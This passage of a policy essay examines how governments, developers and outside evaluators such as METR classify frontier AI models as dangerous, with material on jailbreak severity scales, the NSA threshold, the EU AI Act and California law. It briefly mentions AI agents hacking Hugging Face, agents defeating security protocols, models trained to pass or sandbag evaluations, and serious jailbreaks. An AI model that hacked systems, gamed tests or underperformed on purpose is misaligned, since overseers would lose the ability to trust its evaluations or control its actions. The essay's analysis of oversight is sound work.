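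Anthropic also made commitments to the government:

- early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help with a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry

Anthropic described these as partly existing work and partly new proposals. It did not say they were conditions for lifting the controls, though it announced them the same day. After the controls were lifted, the company was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

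### A draft scale for jailbreaks

The government lifted the controls without an agreed measure of how serious the weakness had been. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no objective standard for rating the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. Software security does have a standard for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which lets a company and a government describe a flaw in the same terms.

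Anthropic then published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks, written with input from its Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
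- how easily an attacker could find the technique

A jailbreak scores CJS-0 if it fails the first step, which checks whether it gives an attacker anything beyond existing tools. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon report would almost certainly have scored zero, because every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has therefore proposed a measure under which it would have won the dispute. That doesn't make the measure wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to check the first step carefully.

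The draft compares a jailbroken model with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but the same response would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, by contrast, has a fixed baseline of 2023. The two kinds of baseline suit different decisions. A moving baseline is useful when officials are deciding whether to switch off one model, because doing so prevents little if attackers can use another. But it has the same drawback here as in Amazon's biological threshold, since each jailbreak may add little even as attackers become far more capable.

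Evaluators can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the real risk, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic's draft gives examples of when to raise the level but does not settle whether the government could do so over a developer's objection.

### GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

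OpenAI had classified the model itself. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that Sol, the most capable of three versions, did not cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, the level above High. In tests on the software behind popular web browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI said it was releasing the model gradually partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model.

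The company agreed to the government's request and began a preview on June 26 with about 20 partners, whose names it shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

The limit applied to all three versions. OpenAI described Terra, the middle one, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already widely available. General capability therefore does not seem to explain why Terra was restricted and GPT-5.5 was not. Officials may have had evidence that Terra was better at hacking, or they may have found it simpler to treat the three versions as one release.

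CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and that night OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official denied that the administration had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

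OpenAI also called its participation voluntary, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept useful tools from the people who needed them, including network defenders. It cooperated because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks." That implies OpenAI expected more delay if it refused. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced its main competitor's best models off the market.

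### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it would not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The executive order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

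The next day, companies including Microsoft went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller developers objected to the secrecy.

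There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and some questions might reveal how to attack real systems. But the questions can stay secret even if the topics and pass mark are published, as with a school exam. Hiding the rules for confidentiality, access and the choice of partners is harder to justify, because they would be of little use to an attacker.

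Secrecy also gives the companies that commented on the draft an advantage. They can plan a release around the framework, while a smaller developer may not know that its model is close to the threshold until it asks. By October 13 the administration had not published the framework. In a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

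### Is this a licensing system?

Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration says it is voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 supports this by stating that it does not authorize any license. The dispute is about both the law and what happens in practice.

According to Just Security, the most likely authority for the June directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company, in an unpublished letter, that it needs an export license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

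On this view, the government had a respectable legal argument, because Congress gave the department the power and nothing in the executive order took it away. The order denies only that one section authorizes licensing. It does not bar agencies from requiring a license under another law, and elsewhere it preserves the powers that departments already have. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue just because officials had ignored the denial.

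The main legal objection is to the directive's breadth. Letters of this kind usually concern particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national and applied to models that had not needed a license before. If the department relied on its power over weapons of mass destruction, it would also have had to connect those weapons to a report about software flaws. That might be possible for a model as capable as Mythos 5, but the department did not make the argument in public. It lifted the controls after 18 days, which left little time for a court to consider these issues.

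Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It complained that the process used in this case met none of those standards.

If Just Security is right about the authority behind the June directive, it was an actual license requirement, not a de facto one. "De facto" fits GPT-5.6 better, because no law required OpenAI to wait, but it let officials approve its customers and released the model widely only after they had finished testing. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a developer that refused a request and suffered no consequences, but there seems to be no public example.

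The government may also have intervened more often than outsiders know. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime." It does not name the models, so it is hard to judge how much pressure the government applied.

Developers still make their own determinations. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public therefore knows how OpenAI classified Astra under its own rules, but the executive order does not require the government to reveal whether Astra is also a covered frontier model.

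The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release, as some bills would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is one of several proposals for strengthening the order. Some of these proposals would add an independent assessor.

### The pause in cryptography research

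By the end of the year, the government was trying to influence research as well as releases. In July, Anthropic had published improved attacks on encryption that its researchers found with Mythos Preview, including one on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The company said none of the attacks affected systems in use.

Later findings were more serious. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. By VandeHei's account, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal the results, and it was unclear whether all three complied.

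Citing Reuters, Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that all three labs paused, Anthropic in October and the others in November. But Wheatley dates the order to halt to the week before the article appeared in early December. The NSA may have asked informally in the autumn and then made a firmer demand, or one of the dates may be wrong.

On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organizations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers. The warning alarmed investors, and bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies coordinated their public statements on December 5 to calm people down.

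In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

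The companies neither announced nor denied a pause, so their statement is compatible with Reuters' account. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated by the pause. The companies may well have complied while arguing in public that they should not have to.

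A pause would also make it harder to classify models. The companies said they test cryptographic ability to learn what a model can do before releasing it, and a serious test of whether a model can break a cipher requires trying to break one. If developers stop trying, neither they nor the government will know how dangerous the next model is. The government could run the tests itself, but it would need early access to every such model, and the executive order makes that access voluntary.

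The NSA is now considering going further by requiring researchers to get US security clearances before continuing this work and demanding the first look at any new code-breaking discovery, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) and Wheatley, both drawing on Reuters. Clearances would probably exclude many of the companies' foreign staff, even from research they had started. Experts doubted the plan was feasible, and Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

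The NSA has a stake in the outcome too. It helps protect American systems, so it wants to know about weaknesses to fix. It also spies on other countries, and a weakness that only the NSA knows about is useful for that. Soghoian said that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." The agency probably has more relevant expertise than any other part of the government, which is a good reason to let its director set the threshold for covered frontier models. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency's defensive work or its spying influenced it.

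## Can outside evaluators settle the question?

The NSA and the AI developers all have interests that could affect how they classify a model, which is a reason to want an outside check. How much an outside evaluator can achieve depends on whether it can run its own tests, review the developer's evidence, publish a conclusion the developer dislikes, or decide for itself whether a model has crossed the developer's threshold. No independent evaluator currently has the last of these powers, and the others vary considerably between arrangements.

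The word "evaluation" can refer to any of these. On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of its "predeployment evaluation" of Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation was mostly a review of Anthropic's evidence, though a reader might have assumed that METR did most of the testing.

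### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The next month, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started doing this with METR. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

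Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the removed information without revealing it, and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Anthropic could veto both the Opus 4.6 review and METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report, under terms agreed before the October announcement. Anthropic did not veto or redact either review. But a veto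 can matter even if it is never used, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get the rest published.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes METR's access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand records, order changes and impose fines. METR has that access at Anthropic's invitation, and its main power is to publish its findings.

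Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. By then, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

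Delaying an outside assessor's report could matter more than redacting it. If the assessor finds before a release that a model is over a threshold but publishes only afterwards, the report can embarrass the company but comes too late to affect the decision to release.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects some of the company's directors, could in principle start a review that executives did not want. In April 2026, Anthropic authorized the trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The approval power is useful because the company might otherwise choose lenient reviewers.

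The trust had not requested a review of the August risk report when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and he thought it should at least do so next time. The trust also cannot make the determination itself, because that is up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a reviewer disagreed with them, the trust could probably respond most strongly through the directors it elects.

### Government institutes

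The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI do more of their own testing. Both look for capabilities that matter to national security, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and try to break developers' safeguards. They didn't need Moonshot's permission to test Kimi K3's ability to carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network, because anyone could download the weights. But they need a developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release.

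Developers can refuse outside evaluation. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the British institute. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June.

Neither institute can order a developer to restrict a model. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, forced Anthropic to act in June, but the order came from the department, not CAISI's testers. The NSA's director can make a determination under Executive Order 14409, but developers take part voluntarily and the resulting label requires little of them.

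| Arrangement | Own tests | Access to the developer's evidence | Publication | Makes the determination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Can use internal tools | Extensive | Yes, with some redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope | Yes, with redactions and possible delay | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Risk reports and briefings | Can request an outside review | No |
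| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Yes, but need consent before release | Whatever the developer shares | Some results | No |
| NSA | Yes, if the developer takes part | Whatever the developer shares | Threshold and tests are classified | Only for the "covered" label |

### A disagreement about a factor of two

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator can add without the power to decide. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

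METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The small difference matters because Anthropic's AI-research threshold is two. The public wording placed the company below the threshold, while the private wording left the question open. The public learned this because METR had read both versions and could publish its view.

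METR also made its own assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. The main benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

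| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The team did not fully agree on the overall judgment, which also drew on evidence it could not publish. The AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

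Even an exact figure for the pace would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy compares it with, among other things, the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without it would be 1.2. The ratio is then:

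2 / 1.2 = 1.67

That is below the threshold. If the current pace is 3, AI is responsible for 1.6 of the increase, and the ratio is 3 / 1.4 = 2.14, which is above the threshold. This calculation is rough and assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period. If it did contribute, both ratios would be higher. METR's evidence is therefore compatible with Anthropic being above or below the threshold, which fits METR's conclusion that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed it by July.

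Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. METR's work may have contributed, but the company had already warned investors that this might happen soon.

METR's earlier review of the Opus 4.6 report had a smaller but clearer effect. METR objected that Anthropic had counted as a "no" the employee who never directly answered the crucial survey question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also published a second version of its review without that objection. It recommended that future surveys use neutral wording, include more people and offer an answer such as "Very unlikely," meaning less than a 1 percent chance. METR said it wanted to move away from letting Anthropic veto its reviews, and by October Anthropic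 had agreed to give up the veto.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Because of the redactions, readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," even though METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

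Anthropic's other reason, that the details could help its competitors move faster, is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was investigating. But any developer could use the same reason to withhold the evidence its critics most want to see. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

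It is unclear whether the narrower redaction terms that Anthropic announced in October would have made much difference. METR's assessment began two months before the announcement, and Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from it. Information about model architecture is still off limits under the new terms, and it could include some of the best evidence about faster research.

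Outside evaluators have the same trouble with tests as the companies do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Even a fully independent evaluator facing no redactions would need a test that the best models do not simply pass.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to check it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that companies do not make standardized claims about this risk and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. For example, a company may report good results on tests of a model's behavior, but training may have taught the model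 to do well on those tests.

If Cotra is right, evaluators can help most for now by publishing evidence that other people can argue about. Anthropic is in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis without the data that Anthropic removed.

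### The evaluators' own interests

METR says it takes no money from leading AI companies. Anthropic did not pay for METR's assessment there, but it did provide free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need a contract from Anthropic.

METR does need access to confidential data, without which it could not have made its assessment. Anthropic was free to decline individual requests, though METR got more than it expected. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. METR has some protection, though not as much as a legal right to stay would give it, because it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and because a developer would look bad if it removed a well-known evaluator.

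Companies also have legitimate reasons to be careful about which evaluators they give access to. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target.

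In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The claim about independence rests partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

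The point about staffing is hard to dispute. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on its assessment for about eleven weeks. That was enough to analyze one question in depth, but not to assess every threshold at a company that says its pace of development has sharply increased. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its publication terms, which don't include a veto. This addresses part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

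The criticism became political in September. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives saw existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry that AI could cause human extinction.

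Critics questioned METR's independence when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That is a good answer to the charge that the investigator was judging a spouse's company at the time, but a rule as strict as the one for accountants would probably bar the investigator from future work on OpenAI. Critics also pointed to an Anthropic employee who had left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

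The two criticisms imply opposite errors. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might go easy on the company, while one who expects AI to cause extinction would probably be quicker to say that a model had crossed the line, because they would consider a missed danger far worse than a needless restriction. METR's published verdicts fit neither prediction well. In two reviews, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but criticized how the company had presented its evidence. Two reviews of one company are only modest evidence of independence.

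The White House position is also hard to defend by its own standard. Curi reports that the White House favors letting the industry find ways to police itself, but if a friendship with someone at Anthropic makes an evaluator untrustworthy, Anthropic's own executives should be even less trustworthy.

Other candidates have different conflicts of interest. Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients, who can take their business elsewhere. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival developer would have little reason to be lenient, much as American inspectors had no reason to go easy on a Soviet missile factory. But it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate a danger and to copy what it saw. For now, each of these checks also requires the developer's consent. Henry Papadatos, the executive director of SaferAI, welcomed companies'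 disclosures but said they were "only based on their goodwill," which he did not think was enough.

### A check on the NSA

The NSA's classification of models has no outside check. Under the June executive order, its director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this weakens the system's credibility because nobody else with the technical expertise is in a position to catch mistakes.

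It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers are research organizations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure facilities and staff who know AI and cybersecurity, and they have already worked with the agencies that the order put in charge of testing. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The proposal concludes that they "hold no stake" in whether a model gets the label.

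The centers would be well placed to find technical errors. An assessor could notice, for example, that the NSA had underestimated a model by testing it with a poor harness, or that a test no longer distinguished strong models from weak ones. The extra step would take time, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, facilities and staff.

The centers are much less independent of the NSA than of the developers. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The NSA also sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on the list. The centers would gain little from declaring a model safe or dangerous, but they could lose something by telling an important customer that it was wrong. Their ties to the NSA matter most where an outside check would be most valuable, in testing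 the suspicion that the agency's interest in spying affects where it sets the threshold.

Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal borrows this arrangement from FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services, in which an independent assessor checks a service's security and officials decide whether to authorize it. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company can see what it must meet and argue that the assessor made a mistake. A developer whose model crosses a classified threshold could not do that, and the public might not learn that an assessor had disagreed with the NSA.

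The assessors would be more useful if they could report disagreements to someone outside the Department of Defense, such as the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can see classified material. The assessors still could not overrule the NSA, but the agency would have to explain its position to outsiders.

The proposal's other half needs less secrecy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would consult the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. A company that runs a power grid could then see whether it qualified and object if the government turned it down.

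## What would a shared classification need?

Developers, the NSA and outside evaluators can each judge whether the same model is dangerous, but no procedure settles their disagreements. A shared classification would need a procedure that all of them accepted before knowing the result. They could still disagree about the model afterwards, as the losing side in a court case can disagree with the ruling.

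In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked for "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards and for mandatory, independent audits. That would change who sets the rules, but the Fable 5 dispute showed that a government can also restrict a model without saying what rule it is applying.

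### The requirements

A published criterion has to specify the attacker and the help the attacker already has. Developers' biological thresholds used vague words and different baselines, so two companies could in good faith put the same model in different classes. A clearer criterion for hacking might cover any model that lets a small criminal group with ordinary computer skills break into a typical company network in at least 20 percent of attempts. It would count only attacks that the group could not have carried out with the tools publicly available in January 2026. People would know what to test, even if they disagreed about the 20 percent figure.

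A criterion can include a number and still be unclear. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures set a minimum severity but not a minimum probability. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 90 percent chance of contributing to one that kills 40. Only the first model exceeds the threshold, although its expected deaths are 0.06 and the second model's are 36.

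Evaluators also need a common test protocol with a set level of elicitation. Without one, they could disagree about a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose puzzle scores depended heavily on the harness. The protocol should fix the number of attempts, the budget for each and the tools the model can use. It should also require the developer to hand over the settings it uses for its own product benchmarks, since those probably produce the model's best performance.

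Even with a clear criterion and a common protocol, some results will be close to the line. Suppose evaluators give a model 100 attempts at the hacking test, and whoever has the burden of proof must show that the result would be less than 5 percent likely for a model exactly at the 20 percent line. Treating the attempts as independent, the binomial distribution gives these verdicts:

| Successes in 100 attempts | If the developer must rule out danger | If the government must prove danger |
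|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | Under the line | Under the line |
| 14 to 27 | Over the line | Under the line |
| 28 or more | Over the line | Over the line |

If a model succeeds in 14 to 27 of 100 attempts, its class depends only on who bears the burden of proof. Putting that burden on the developer also encourages thorough testing, because a developer who ran only 20 attempts could clear the model only if every attempt failed, while one who ran 100 could clear it with up to 13 successes.

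The burden of proof could depend on the consequence of classifying a model as dangerous. Filters and access limits are fairly minor measures, so a developer might have to apply them unless it can rule out danger. Taking a model away from every customer is far more disruptive, so the government should have to show that the model crosses the threshold. Anthropic voluntarily followed the first part of this rule when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

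The assessor should be separate from whoever writes the criterion, because a body that does both can change the criterion to fit its verdict. Anthropic was free to reword its AI-research threshold as its models approached it, and the NSA's director both sets and applies the threshold for covered frontier models. If the two jobs are separate, an assessor who thinks the threshold is in the wrong place has to say so publicly and still apply it.

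Assessors need access to the evidence, including a version of the model without safeguards and the tests the developer ran but did not report. METR had extensive access at Anthropic, but redactions prevented readers from checking its analysis. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the work confidentially and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but would no longer depend on a single organization.

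An appeal needs a deadline and someone with the power to decide it. The INF Treaty had a commission for complaints, but the commission could not settle the dispute over the 9M729 missile. People other than the developer must also be able to appeal, because a developer has no reason to contest a mistaken verdict that its model is safe.

Finally, the criterion should change on a schedule, with new wording applying only to models that enter testing afterwards. Anthropic's July revision may have been an improvement, but its timing would have raised fewer questions if the company had set the date a year in advance.

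### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already has a procedure for classifying models. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to test the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares this threshold with American proposals that set one ten times as high.

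A common rule of thumb for the amount of computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model would be just over the threshold, and its developer could work that out before training began. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject arguments that lack enough support.

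The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. This could cover a small but very capable model, like OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024. The alerts also let experts outside the company contest a classification that is too low.

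The appeal process for developers is slow. A company whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons. It can go to court, but that usually takes even longer. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to the considerably more capable Claude Mythos Preview in about two months, so a developer might win its case only after customers had moved on to another model.

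The criterion is also less clear than the compute figure makes it look. Exceeding that figure only creates a presumption that a model belongs to the class. The underlying definition covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the baseline rises as those models improve. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might stop meeting the definition once better models appeared, even though it was just as dangerous. The term "systemic risk" also doesn't distinguish a model whose main danger is biological from one whose main danger is hacking. The class is useful for deciding which companies have to investigate their models, but it gives little indication of what they will find.

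### California

California's SB 53 leaves the classification to developers. It requires them to follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can enforce this with civil penalties, according to the California Legislature's digest. The state can therefore penalize a company for breaking its own rules, but not for writing lenient ones. This may encourage developers to set vague thresholds, which are harder to violate.

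There is a reasonable case for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that the companies have much of the relevant expertise and that rules written too early may lock in bad policy. SB 53 makes developers disclose evidence that legislators can use later, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the public can't use California's public records law to obtain the incident reports that companies send to the state, or their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

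In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. One creates state-approved organizations to check AI systems, and the other requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. A developer that hires one can mention the audit in court if sued over harm from its AI, but the audit does not settle the case.

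Newsom also ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws that month. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The recommendations came out on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists three main ones:

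- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

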